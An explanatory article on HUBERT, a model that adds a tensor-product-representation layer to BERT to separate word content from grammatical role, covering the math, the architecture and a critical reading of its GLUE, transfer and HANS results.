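# HUBERT: adding tensor product representations to BERT

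## The idea behind HUBERT: separating what a word means from the role it plays

HUBERT is a neural network for English text that adds a layer to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The added layer rewrites BERT's vector for each word as a combination of two vectors, one for what the word means and one for the role it plays in its sentence. Mehrad Moradshahi, Hamid Palangi, Monica Lam, Paul Smolensky and Jianfeng Gao proposed the design in *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer across NLP Tasks* so that what a network learns on one language task would carry over to others. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in October 2019 and revised it in April 2021. Moradshahi, of Stanford University, did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. The name is a recursive acronym for "HUBERT Untangles BERT". The model is distinct from Meta AI's *HuBERT* (2021), which processes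 speech, and from the Hungarian version of BERT that Nemeskey presented in *Introducing huBERT*.

### BERT, fine-tuning and transfer

BERT takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. HUBERT uses the 12-layer base version of BERT, in which each vector has 768 numbers. The vector depends on context, so "bark" gets different vectors in a sentence about a dog and a sentence about a tree.

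Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and had the model guess the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task needs human labels, so the training text could be this large.

A network trained this way is good at filling gaps but little else. To adapt it to a particular task, Devlin and colleagues added one output layer and trained the whole network further on labelled examples, such as pairs of sentences that people had marked as paraphrases or not. This step, called fine-tuning, adjusts all of the model's roughly 110 million parameters and produces a separate copy of the model for each task.

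All these copies start from the same parameters, so they share whatever BERT picked up from raw text, but they learn nothing from one another. That can be wasteful. MNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, has 393,000 training pairs, while RTE, which calls for much the same judgement, has 2,500. By 2019, other groups had tried fine-tuning BERT on a large task first (the source task) and then on a small one (the target task), hoping the first round would help the second. Moradshahi and colleagues judged those results inconsistent, with the extra round often making the model worse, and concluded that the architecture itself needed changing.

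### Grammar is in the vectors, but where?

The diagnosis behind HUBERT started from earlier research on what BERT's vectors contain. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze the model and trained small classifiers to predict linguistic labels from its vectors. The classifiers received only the vectors for the words being labelled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. They recovered parts of speech, syntactic relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference, and this information tended to appear in roughly that order from the lower layers to the higher ones.

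Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern in the vectors does not reveal how the model uses it. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of such studies, agreed that syntactic information is recoverable from BERT's token vectors, but also cited evidence that BERT handles negation badly and barely reacts to malformed input. A model can encode the difference between subject and object in its 768-number token vectors and still answer a question by counting shared words.

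Moradshahi and colleagues attributed the trouble to BERT's encoding, in which, they wrote, content and grammatical role are "fully entangled". That is probably too strong. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, which they cited, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) found that a simple classifier could tell word senses apart by position in BERT's vector space, and that it did about as well after a trained projection reduced the 768 dimensions to 128. They suggested that meaning and syntax occupy separate, complementary subspaces of the same vector. Their evidence is not overwhelming, because a random projection to 128 dimensions scored less than two percentage points below the trained one, so the trained subspace may not hold much more information about word sense than a random one.

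A weaker version of the diagnosis still holds, and it is enough to motivate HUBERT. BERT's vectors may have some structure, but nothing in the architecture marks one part as content and another as role, so there is no built-in way to transfer only the grammatical part of what a model has learned.

### Tensor product representations

HUBERT is designed to build in an old distinction from linguistics between a role, which is a position in a sentence, and a filler, which is the content that occupies it. In the paper's example, "Kim referred to herself during the speech", Kim is the subject. Kim could be the object of another sentence and would still be the same person with the same properties. The subject role also keeps its identity whoever fills it.

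It is not obvious how a neural network could separate a word's meaning from its role. In the late 1980s the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were inadequate as models of thought because they could not properly represent structured objects such as sentences. Smolensky, who later co-wrote the HUBERT paper, gave a constructive reply in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He had already outlined it in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987).

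His method, the tensor product representation (TPR), first breaks a structure into pairs of fillers and roles. It then binds each pair by taking the tensor product of its two vectors, which is a table of every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. Finally, it adds the tables together.

Take "Kim saw Lee" and leave the verb aside. Let the fillers be Kim = (1, 2) and Lee = (3, 1), and the roles subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Writing fillers down the side and roles along the top, the two bindings are

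$$\text{Kim}\otimes\text{subject}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Lee}\otimes\text{object}=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and their sum, which stands for the whole structure, is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

To find out who the subject is, multiply this matrix by the subject vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\text{Kim}.$$

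Multiplying by the object vector gives (3, 1), which is Lee. For "Lee saw Kim" the same procedure produces a different matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

so the representation keeps the two sentences apart. Adding the filler vectors alone would not: Kim plus Lee is (4, 3) in either order.

The example works so neatly because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose object were (1, 1) instead. The matrix for "Kim saw Lee" becomes

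$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by the subject vector now gives (4, 3), which is Kim with the whole of Lee added on. Smolensky called this intrusion, and showed that its size depends on how far the role vectors overlap. It is curable, though. Multiply by (1, −1) and the answer is (1, 2), exactly Kim. The vector (1, −1) does the job because its product with the subject vector is 1 and its product with the object vector is 0, so it lets one filler through and blocks the other. In general, if $u_j$ is a vector whose product with role $r_j$ is 1 and whose product with every other role is 0, then

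$$\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)u_j=\sum_i f_i\,(r_i\cdot u_j)=f_j.$$

Such a vector exists for every role only if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If we add a third role at (2, 3) to the earlier subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), it equals twice the subject plus three times the object. A vector that blocks both subject and object has a product of 0 with each, so its product with (2, 3) is 2 × 0 + 3 × 0 = 0. It therefore blocks the third role too, and no vector can recover that role's filler without mixing in at least one of the others.

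Smolensky pointed out that *n* independent vectors need at least *n* numbers each. Fillers do not have to be independent when the aim is to look up a filler by its role. Moradshahi and colleagues argued that they should not be, since many words have similar meanings and are nearly interchangeable.

Recent evidence suggests that some networks develop a similar structure without being designed to. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) took sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", wrote each as three filler-role pairs, and fitted TPRs, followed by a linear transformation, to the vectors that six existing models produced for them. The fit accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors from three text-embedding models, including ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and over 60% in those from three large language models. All the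 sentences came from one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, so they were far less varied than ordinary English. The result supports HUBERT's use of TPRs, but it also raises the question of how much separation is left for an added layer to do.

### Learning the fillers and roles

In Smolensky's 1990 account, the theorist chooses the roles and decides which word fills each one. To handle real text this way, a system would have to parse every sentence first. HUBERT became possible once a network could learn both the roles and which words fill them.

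*Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) did this with a system that reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the stretch that answers a question. The system replaces one layer of an existing model, BiDAF. For each word, the new layer spreads its attention over 100 fillers (called symbols in the paper) and 20 roles, combines the vectors in each set according to that attention, and binds the two results with a tensor product. A penalty during training pushes the layer towards picking one filler and one role per word. The fillers and roles have no meaning at the start of training, and the training data contained only passages, questions and answers, without grammatical labels.

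Some of the roles nevertheless came to match grammatical categories. When a word activated role 9 strongly, it was a determiner such as "the" or "an" 96% of the time. Role 6 separated subjects from objects, at least for pronouns, where English marks the difference. High attention to this role occurred for 111 of 124 instances of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only one of 27 instances of "him" and none of 34 of "them". The fillers tended to reflect meaning, with one corresponding to occupations and another to countries and regions.

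The match was loose. Role 17 went mostly to verbs and adjectives, but only 4% of verbs received it, and at least one filler had no identifiable theme. The researchers also found their interpretations by looking through the trained network for patterns, which favours the roles that happen to make sense. The new system answered 63.8% of the validation questions with an exact match, against 62.8% for BiDAF, and 66.6% of the test questions, against 67.1%. Palangi and colleagues concluded that interpretability had not reduced accuracy, but they measured accuracy on a network with 600 fillers and 100 roles and interpreted a much smaller one with 100 fillers and 20 roles.

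The experiment shows that a network trained only to answer questions can learn to use some of its role vectors in a recognisably grammatical way. It involved only one task, so it did not show whether those roles would be useful for another.

### The hypothesis

English grammar is the same whether the task is to spot duplicate questions or to tell a favourable review from a hostile one, but the vocabulary and the meanings that matter change from one dataset to the next. If a network such as HUBERT keeps grammar separate from vocabulary and meaning, the role vectors it learned on the first task should be usable on the second, and the fillers can be carried over or learned afresh as the new task requires. Plain BERT doesn't offer this choice because the general and task-specific parts of what it learned are in the same parameters.

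This argument has two possible weaknesses. First, nothing forces the learned roles to be grammatical. Moradshahi and colleagues relied on the precedent of the question-answering network, and they described the role vector in their own layer only as "presumably grammatical". Second, BERT already learns a good deal of grammar in its original training, so transferred roles can help only if training on the source task adds something useful. They set out to test the hypothesis that it does, and that roles learned for one language task should therefore make it easier to learn another.

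## How HUBERT's added layer works

To test this, Moradshahi and colleagues added a layer on top of BERT that assigns a filler and a role to every token without anyone labelling either. The layer learns a table of 50 filler vectors and a table of 35 role vectors, each vector 32 numbers long. It represents each token as a weighted mix of fillers bound to a weighted mix of roles. The whole network, including BERT, is trained together using only the task's labels.

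### From a token to a matrix

Take "Kim" in "Kim saw Lee". BERT's last layer produces a vector $v_t$ of 768 numbers for this token. The vector then enters two separate Transformer layers, one for fillers and one for roles. A Transformer layer is the building block that BERT stacks 12 times. It adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of information from all the tokens in the text, a step called attention, and then passes the result through a small network. In the paper's notation, where S stands for "symbol" (filler) and R for role,

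$$h_S=\text{Transformer}_S(v_t),\qquad h_R=\text{Transformer}_R(v_t).$$

Both layers take the vectors of the whole text as input, although the notation shows only one token's vector. The layers have the same design and differ only in their learned weights.

Next, a matrix $W_S$ turns $h_S$ into 50 scores, one per filler, and a matrix $W_R$ turns $h_R$ into 35 scores, one per role. The softmax function converts each set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

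$$a_S=\text{softmax}(W_S h_S/T),\qquad a_R=\text{softmax}(W_R h_R/T).$$

$T$ is a number called the temperature, explained below. With $S$ as the filler table (32 rows, 50 columns) and $R$ as the role table (32 rows, 35 columns), the layer mixes the columns of each table according to these weights and binds the two results:

$$s=S a_S,\qquad r=R a_R,\qquad x=s\otimes r=s\,r^{\top}.$$

The result $x$ is a 32 by 32 matrix. It has 1,024 entries, more than the 768 in BERT's vector, but it can hold less information because the 32 numbers in $s$ and the 32 in $r$ determine every entry. Everything the layer passes on about "Kim" has to fit into those 64 numbers, which makes the layer a bottleneck.

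### Temperature

A word usually has one grammatical role at a time, or at most a few, so Moradshahi and colleagues wanted most of the weight to fall on one filler and one role. They divide the scores by a small temperature, which exaggerates the differences between them, and then apply softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

Suppose there are only two roles, subject and object, and "Kim" scores (2, 1). At temperature 1 the weights are

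$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}}\approx0.73,\qquad \frac{e^{1}}{e^{2}+e^{1}}\approx0.27.$$

At temperature 0.1 the scores become (20, 10) and the weights are about 0.99995 and 0.00005. With the vectors from the earlier example, Kim = (1, 2), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the two bindings are

$$T=1:\ \begin{pmatrix}0.73&0.27\\1.46&0.54\end{pmatrix},\qquad T=0.1:\ \begin{pmatrix}1.00&0.00\\2.00&0.00\end{pmatrix}.$$

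At the higher temperature Kim is mostly subject and partly object. At the lower one Kim is the subject, to two decimal places.

A fixed temperature is a weak constraint, though. If training makes every number in $W_R$ ten times smaller, a temperature of 0.1 yields exactly the mixture that temperature 1 would have given. So a low temperature makes near-single choices easier to reach without preventing the network from drifting back to mixtures. The penalty in the question-answering network of Palangi and colleagues was more direct. For each set of weights it equals

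$$\sum_i a_i^2(1-a_i)^2+\Big(\sum_i a_i^2-1\Big)^2.$$

This is zero when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, and about 0.23 when the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Moradshahi and colleagues did not report the temperature they used, so it is hard to know how close HUBERT came to putting all the weight on one option.

Single choices may also be undesirable for fillers. If every token picked one filler and one role, the layer could represent only 50 × 35 = 1,750 different tokens, and "Kim" would have to share its filler with many other words. Judging whether one sentence entails another often requires distinguishing whether both mention the same person. Mixtures solve this problem but make the fillers harder to interpret.

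### From matrices to an answer

To classify a whole text, HUBERT has to combine the matrices it has produced for each token. Moradshahi and colleagues tried taking the maximum or the mean over tokens, keeping only the matrix for the special token that BERT puts at the start of its input, and joining all the matrices end to end. Joining them worked best in their experiments. A linear layer then projects the resulting long vector down to a smaller one, and a classifier turns that into a probability for each label. Each task has its own classifier, which does not transfer to other tasks.

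The table sizes were chosen based on performance on MNLI, a large entailment task, and kept the same for every experiment. Each model trained for 10 passes through the data, in batches of 256 examples, with the Adamax optimiser and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$.

The equations leave out a further Transformer layer above the TPR layer. According to a footnote, the models behind the reported results included this layer, but future versions would omit it. This matters for the argument about untangling because the extra layer can recombine the content and role that the TPR layer separates, along with information from other tokens, before the classifier. It also adds trainable parameters that plain BERT does not have.

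### The LSTM variant

Moradshahi and colleagues also built a version with LSTMs in place of the two Transformer layers. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time and carries forward two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, as its memory. This version has one LSTM for fillers and one for roles. Each keeps its own cell state, but both take their hidden state from the previous token's binding:

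$$h_S^{(t)},c_S^{(t)}=\text{LSTM}_S\big(v_t,(\text{vec}(x^{(t-1)}),c_S^{(t-1)})\big),$$

and likewise for roles, where vec flattens the matrix into a vector. (The paper prints $x^{(t)}$ on the right-hand side, but its text describes the previous token's binding, and $x^{(t)}$ does not exist yet at that point.) The choice of filler for one word can thus influence the choice of role for the next.

When this version was trained, the entries of the filler and role vectors could fall below $10^{-4}$. Binding multiplies them together, so the entries of the matrix were around $10^{-8}$, and the classifier could hardly tell similar sentences apart. The small values also hurt learning. If a role entry is $10^{-4}$, a change in the filler entry it multiplies changes the product by only a ten-thousandth as much, so the training signal for the filler shrinks by the same factor.

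To correct for very small values, HUBERT multiplies them by a number that starts at about 1,000 and is adjusted during training. It is unclear from the description where this multiplication happens. Scaling both vectors before binding would raise a matrix value of $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, while scaling the finished matrix once would raise it only to $10^{-5}$.

The LSTM and Transformer variants were about equally accurate on MNLI, and Moradshahi and colleagues chose the Transformer for the transfer experiments. It processes all tokens in parallel, which made training and inference more than four times faster. It can also use words both before and after the current one, whereas the LSTM reads in one direction. They also argued that the Transformer solves the problem of vanishing values, because each layer adds its input back to its output and then normalises the result.

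That last argument is only partly convincing. The Transformer variant removes the loop in which a tiny binding becomes the next token's hidden state. But normalisation happens before the softmax, and binding happens after the softmax. The size of the entries in $x$ depends on the two tables and the softmax weights, which work the same way in both variants. According to the footnote about the extra layer, the values entering it were scaled, so the Transformer variant evidently still needed some adjustment.

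### Why the roles should be grammatical

Nothing in $x=s\otimes r$ distinguishes the filler from the role, because swapping them only transposes the matrix. *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (2019), which describes a related system, notes the same symmetry in a footnote and breaks it by providing more fillers than roles. HUBERT also has more fillers than roles, and it uses a second method to break the symmetry.

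Having fewer roles means that more tokens share each one. Moradshahi and colleagues expected this to push general information, such as position in a sentence, into the roles and more specific information, such as word meaning, into the fillers. The pressure is mild in HUBERT. If each token used only one role and one filler, 1,000 tokens would use each role about 29 times on average and each filler 20 times. The network that Palangi and colleagues interpreted had five times as many fillers as roles, and even there the division was incomplete. They described role 17, the one for verbs and adjectives, as semantic, while one filler was used for about 70% of the occurrences of "a" and "an" and another for 74% of the question marks.

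The other device is a term in the training loss. For a text whose correct label is $c^*$, HUBERT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(c^*)+\lambda\left(\lVert RR^{\top}-I_{32}\rVert_F^2+\lVert R^{\top}R-I_{35}\rVert_F^2\right).$$

The first part rewards a high probability for the correct label. In the second part, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. $R^{\top}R$ is a 35 by 35 table of the dot products between role vectors, so it equals the identity matrix $I_{35}$ when all the roles have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. $RR^{\top}$ is the corresponding table for the 32 rows of $R$.

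The term is meant to make exact recovery of fillers possible. This requires the roles, but not the fillers, to be linearly independent, so the term applies only to the role table.

### Checking the argument against the design

The objections that follow are analysis of the published equations and settings, and the paper does not test them.

HUBERT's 35 role vectors have only 32 numbers each, so they cannot all be independent, which is the condition the penalty is meant to encourage. *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (Bansal, Chen and Wang, 2018) developed the two-part penalty for image-recognition networks and explained this limitation. When a matrix has more columns than rows, its columns cannot all be perpendicular to each other, and in practice the penalty can only make the rows perpendicular. In HUBERT, the term multiplied by $\lambda$ is therefore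 always at least 3, one for each role beyond the 32nd.

Fitting 35 roles into 32 dimensions may do little harm. If the penalty reaches its minimum with all 35 roles at the same length, every pair lies within six degrees of a right angle. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that fillers can often be recovered accurately even when the roles are not independent. But the penalty is equally low in a worse case, when 32 roles are orthogonal and the other three have shrunk to zero. A role dimension of 35 or more would have avoided the problem. In their own experiments, Zhang and McCoy always made the role dimension larger than the number of roles.

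The paper gives no value for $\lambda$, so it is also unclear how strongly the penalty acted. With the penalty at its minimum, a typical entry in the role table would be about 0.17. The LSTM variant produced entries below $10^{-4}$, more than a thousand times smaller. Either the penalty had little influence in that variant, or the model mixed roles in a way that made them cancel out.

A more basic problem is that HUBERT hardly needs the recovery property at all. Independence matters when several bindings have been added together and one filler might intrude on another. In HUBERT each token has a matrix of its own, with a single binding in it. Multiply that matrix by any vector $u$ and the result is

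$$x\,u=s\,(r\cdot u),$$

which is always a multiple of the same filler. There is no second filler to intrude, whatever the other 34 roles look like. Concatenation then keeps the tokens apart. Had Moradshahi and colleagues settled on the mean, which they also tried, the result would have been a sum of bindings of the kind Smolensky described (divided by the number of tokens), and independence would have mattered.

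Attention in the extra Transformer layer forms weighted sums over tokens, so bindings from different words can be combined there, and distinct roles might help keep them separable. But no part of the model explicitly looks up a filler by its role. Its 35 roles would also be too few to keep the words of a long sentence separate, because several words would have to share a role and their fillers would be mixed together. The penalty may still be useful because it discourages the roles from becoming nearly identical.

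A role gets its meaning from the role Transformer and $W_R$, which determine which tokens receive it. Orthogonality doesn't make a role grammatical, because it concerns the angles between role vectors, and rotating the whole table would leave the penalty unchanged. The paper lists three sets of parameters that can be transferred between tasks: BERT's own, the filler table and the role table. The role table contains only 35 × 32 = 1,120 numbers. If the role Transformer and $W_R$ are trained from scratch on the new task, a vector used for subjects on the old task could end up being used for punctuation, and it is hard to see what grammatical knowledge would have been transferred.

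High accuracy also would not show that the fillers hold meaning and the roles hold grammar. The model could reach an equally low loss if BERT computed the answer to an entailment question in its own 12 layers and used the fillers and roles only as a code for passing that answer upwards.

### What the roles came to hold

To find out what the roles represented after training, Moradshahi and colleagues took the two highest-weighted roles for each token and counted the parts of speech that went with each pair. One pair occurred almost exclusively with nouns, another was associated with punctuation, and a third occurred with every kind of word.

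The use of pairs in the analysis suggests that the trained model was mixing roles. If the temperature had produced nearly single choices, as in the example at 0.1, the runner-up would have had almost no weight, so there would have been little reason to include it.

The counts are encouraging because the model was not given part-of-speech labels, but they are weak evidence that the roles encode syntax. "Kim" is a noun in both "Kim saw Lee" and "Lee saw Kim", so a role that picks out nouns does not separate subject from object, the distinction that motivated the design. A role could also pick out nouns largely from the identity of the word, which the filler is supposed to represent. Punctuation is even easier to pick out, since recognising a full stop requires no grammar. And 35 roles can form 595 pairs, so a few pairs would probably match some part of speech even if the roles had no general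 tendency to do so.

Palangi and colleagues' earlier comparison of "he" with "him" was a better test in this respect, because the two words differ in grammatical function but share a part of speech and most of their meaning. Another option is to compare fillers and roles directly, as Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) did in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, for a later model with a learned table of 50 roles in each layer. They trained classifiers to predict linguistic labels for the next word of a summary from the role vectors and from the filler vectors separately. The role vectors held much of the syntactic information, such as whether the word would be the object of the main verb, and the fillers held more of the semantic information, such as whether it would be a person's name. Moradshahi and colleagues did not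 run this comparison on HUBERT.

Even a clear difference between the two would not show whether the model uses its roles as roles. Testing that requires changing a role and observing the effect on the model's behavior. McCoy and colleagues did this with a large language model that has no built-in TPR layer. They edited its internal vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The same experiment would be simpler in HUBERT, where the role is already a separate vector that could be replaced without changing the filler.

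## What the experiments found

Moradshahi and colleagues judged HUBERT by its accuracy on language tasks, most of them from GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine tests of English language understanding. Each task has a development set of labelled examples that the model does not train on.

### The check on MNLI

Before testing transfer, Moradshahi and colleagues checked that the new layer did not lower accuracy. They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on its development set. Plain BERT had an accuracy of 84.15%, and BERT with an ordinary LSTM on top had 84.17%. HUBERT reached 84.26% in its LSTM version and 84.30% in its Transformer version.

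The HUBERT paper concludes that the layer does not reduce accuracy and can even improve it. Only the first claim is well supported. The gap between 84.15% and 84.30% is about 15 examples out of 9,815. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, a range that includes the scores of all four models in the HUBERT paper.

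### How the transfer tests worked

For each target task, Moradshahi and colleagues trained three copies of each model without transfer and kept the most accurate as the baseline. They then trained a copy on the source task and used some of its parameters to initialize a new copy, which they trained on the target task. The transferred parameters could still change during this training.

Plain BERT could transfer only its own weights to the target task. HUBERT could transfer any combination of BERT's weights, the filler table and the role table, which gives seven options excluding "none". Moradshahi and colleagues tried all seven with a single seed and reported the one that scored highest on the target task's development set. For BERT, they reported the best of three seeds.

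Picking the best of seven inflates the result somewhat. The paper reports a standard deviation between BERT runs of 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the task. Suppose transfer did nothing and scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best of seven runs would then beat an average run by about 0.54 points, and the best of three would beat it by about 0.34, so HUBERT would show a gain of about 0.2 points from selection alone. That is small, but several of the gains below are under one point.

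An advantage found this way may also disappear on new examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the 12-layer BERT on a small paraphrase task. The top 15% of runs on the validation set, roughly equivalent to choosing one in seven, were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

### Transfer from MNLI

The experiments with MNLI as the source task used five target tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, in QQP whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and in SST whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. RTE and SNLI are entailment tasks, like MNLI. All figures are percentages, and gains are in percentage points.

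| Target | BERT baseline | BERT after transfer | Gain | HUBERT baseline | HUBERT after transfer | Gain | What HUBERT carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 91.60 | 91.27 | −0.33 | 90.56 | 91.16 | +0.60 | BERT, fillers |
| QQP | 91.45 | 91.12 | −0.33 | 90.81 | 91.42 | +0.61 | roles |
| RTE | 71.12 | 73.65 | +2.53 | 61.73 | 74.01 | +12.28 | BERT, fillers, roles |
| SNLI | 90.45 | 90.69 | +0.24 | 90.66 | 91.36 | +0.70 | BERT, roles |
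| SST | 93.23 | 92.78 | −0.45 | 91.28 | 92.43 | +1.15 | BERT, roles |

HUBERT improved on every task, while BERT got worse on three, which Moradshahi and colleagues took as confirmation of their hypothesis. But BERT's losses were slight. On SST, it classified four fewer sentences correctly out of 872.

HUBERT's 12.28-point gain on RTE after transfer from MNLI, the most impressive figure in the paper, looks much less impressive as a count of examples. The percentages fit a development set of 277 examples, though the paper lists 276. Without transfer, BERT got 197 right and HUBERT got 171. After transfer, BERT got 204 and HUBERT got 205. HUBERT gained 34 examples, but 26 of those only brought it level with BERT without transfer, and it finished one example ahead of BERT with transfer.

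One likely reason HUBERT started so low is that it had too many new parameters to learn from too little training. If its filler and role Transformers are the same size as BERT's own layers, they have about 14 million parameters in total, all starting from random values. Ten passes through RTE's 2,500 training examples in batches of 256 make at most 100 updates. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) recommended 20 passes in batches of 16 for small datasets, which would be about 3,100 updates on RTE. Their advice was for the 24-layer BERT, and they saw no instability in the 12-layer version, but neither model has a large untrained layer on top.

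Even after transfer, HUBERT scored below BERT without transfer on QNLI (91.16% against 91.60%), QQP (91.42% against 91.45%) and SST (92.43% against 93.23%). HUBERT compared best with BERT on SNLI, where it was slightly ahead before transfer and 0.67 points ahead after transfer.

Moradshahi and colleagues acknowledged in the caption to their results that HUBERT's final accuracy was "slightly worse for some experiments", but wrote that it had positive transfer everywhere and interpretable embeddings, which were the emphasis of the work. That is fair in principle, since research on transfer need not aim for the highest score. But a gain over a model's own baseline is only informative if that baseline is reasonable, because anything that makes a model worse at learning a small task from scratch leaves more room for transfer to help.

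The hypothesis was that roles would transfer, and the table shows that the best combination of transferred parts included them on four of the five tasks. On three of those, it also included BERT's weights. QQP was the only task where transferring the roles alone worked best, and that gain of 0.61 points is the paper's clearest support for the hypothesis. However, it comes from one seed, on a task where BERT's scores had a standard deviation of 0.4. The paper doesn't report results for the six losing combinations, so readers can't tell, for example, how much worse HUBERT would have done on RTE if only BERT's weights had been transferred.

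### Transfer from QQP

Moradshahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with QQP as the source.

| Target | BERT baseline | BERT after transfer | Gain | HUBERT baseline | HUBERT after transfer | Gain | What HUBERT carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 91.60 | 90.96 | −0.64 | 88.32 | 90.55 | +2.23 | fillers, roles |
| MNLI | 84.15 | 84.41 | +0.26 | 84.30 | 85.24 | +0.94 | fillers, roles |
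| RTE | 71.12 | 62.45 | −8.67 | 61.73 | 65.70 | +3.97 | fillers |
| SNLI | 90.45 | 90.88 | +0.43 | 90.63 | 91.20 | +0.57 | roles |
| SST | 93.23 | 92.09 | −1.14 | 86.12 | 91.06 | +4.94 | BERT, fillers, roles |

HUBERT again gained on every task. But two of its baselines were much lower than before, even though a baseline involves no source task. SST fell from 91.28% to 86.12% and QNLI from 90.56% to 88.32%. According to a footnote, this was because the number used to scale up HUBERT's very small entries had a different value.

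The results in that footnote erase the two gains from QQP, because changing the scaling value alone helped about as much as transfer did. With the earlier value, HUBERT scored 91.28% on SST without transfer, compared with 91.06% here after transfer. On QNLI, the scores were 90.56% without transfer and 90.55% with it.

On RTE, BERT got much worse after training on QQP and HUBERT did not, but HUBERT's 65.70% is still well below the 71.12% that BERT reached with no transfer. HUBERT compares better with BERT on MNLI, where its 85.24% is higher than the score of any of the 100 BERT runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen.

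### The test sets

GLUE's test labels are private, so Moradshahi and colleagues submitted the HUBERT models that had done best on the development sets to GLUE's scoring server. They compared the results with BERT's published scores, which were obtained without transfer.

| Target | BERT, no transfer | HUBERT after MNLI | HUBERT after QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 90.50 | 90.50 | 90.70 |
| QQP | 89.20 | 89.30 | – |
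| MNLI | 84.60 | – | 84.70 |
| RTE | 66.40 | 69.30 | 63.20 |
| SNLI | 89.20 | 90.35 | 90.36 |
| SST | 93.50 | 92.60 | 91.00 |

On MNLI, HUBERT's lead over untransferred BERT shrinks from 1.09 points on the development set to 0.1 on the test set. HUBERT still leads on SNLI. (According to the caption, BERT's scores come from the GLUE leaderboard, but SNLI is not a GLUE task, so the source of that score is unclear.) On RTE, HUBERT is 2.9 points ahead of BERT after transfer from MNLI and 3.2 behind after transfer from QQP. The test results don't compare HUBERT with BERT when both have had transfer, which is the comparison needed to test the paper's claim.

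### HANS

The last experiment used HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built to catch models that judge entailment by superficial resemblance. It targets three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: assume that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
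- Constituent: assume that a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

MNLI encourages these shortcuts. Its training set has 2,158 examples where lexical overlap gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. In HANS, each shortcut is right half the time. A model that follows all three would answer "entailment" every time, scoring 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the other half.

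Moradshahi and colleagues tested BERT and HUBERT after training on MNLI, and again after further training on SNLI (marked with a plus sign). The last row below is the average of the three non-entailment scores.

| Group of examples | BERT | BERT+ | HUBERT | HUBERT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.59 | 61.03 | 52.31 | 63.22 |
| Entailment: lexical overlap | 95.32 | 98.70 | 98.30 | 95.52 |
| Entailment: subsequence | 99.32 | 99.96 | 99.92 | 99.76 |
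| Entailment: constituent | 99.44 | 100.00 | 99.40 | 99.32 |
| Non-entailment: lexical overlap | 53.40 | 55.22 | 8.40 | 70.02 |
| Non-entailment: subsequence | 8.86 | 2.92 | 2.32 | 3.76 |
| Non-entailment: constituent | 25.20 | 9.40 | 5.52 | 10.92 |
| Non-entailment average | 29.2 | 22.5 | 5.4 | 28.2 |

The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 5.7 points on the non-entailment examples, from 22.5% for BERT+ to 28.2% for HUBERT+. But BERT without SNLI scored 29.2% on these examples and also had the best overall score. Adding SNLI made BERT worse and HUBERT much better, which brought HUBERT to roughly the level of BERT without SNLI.

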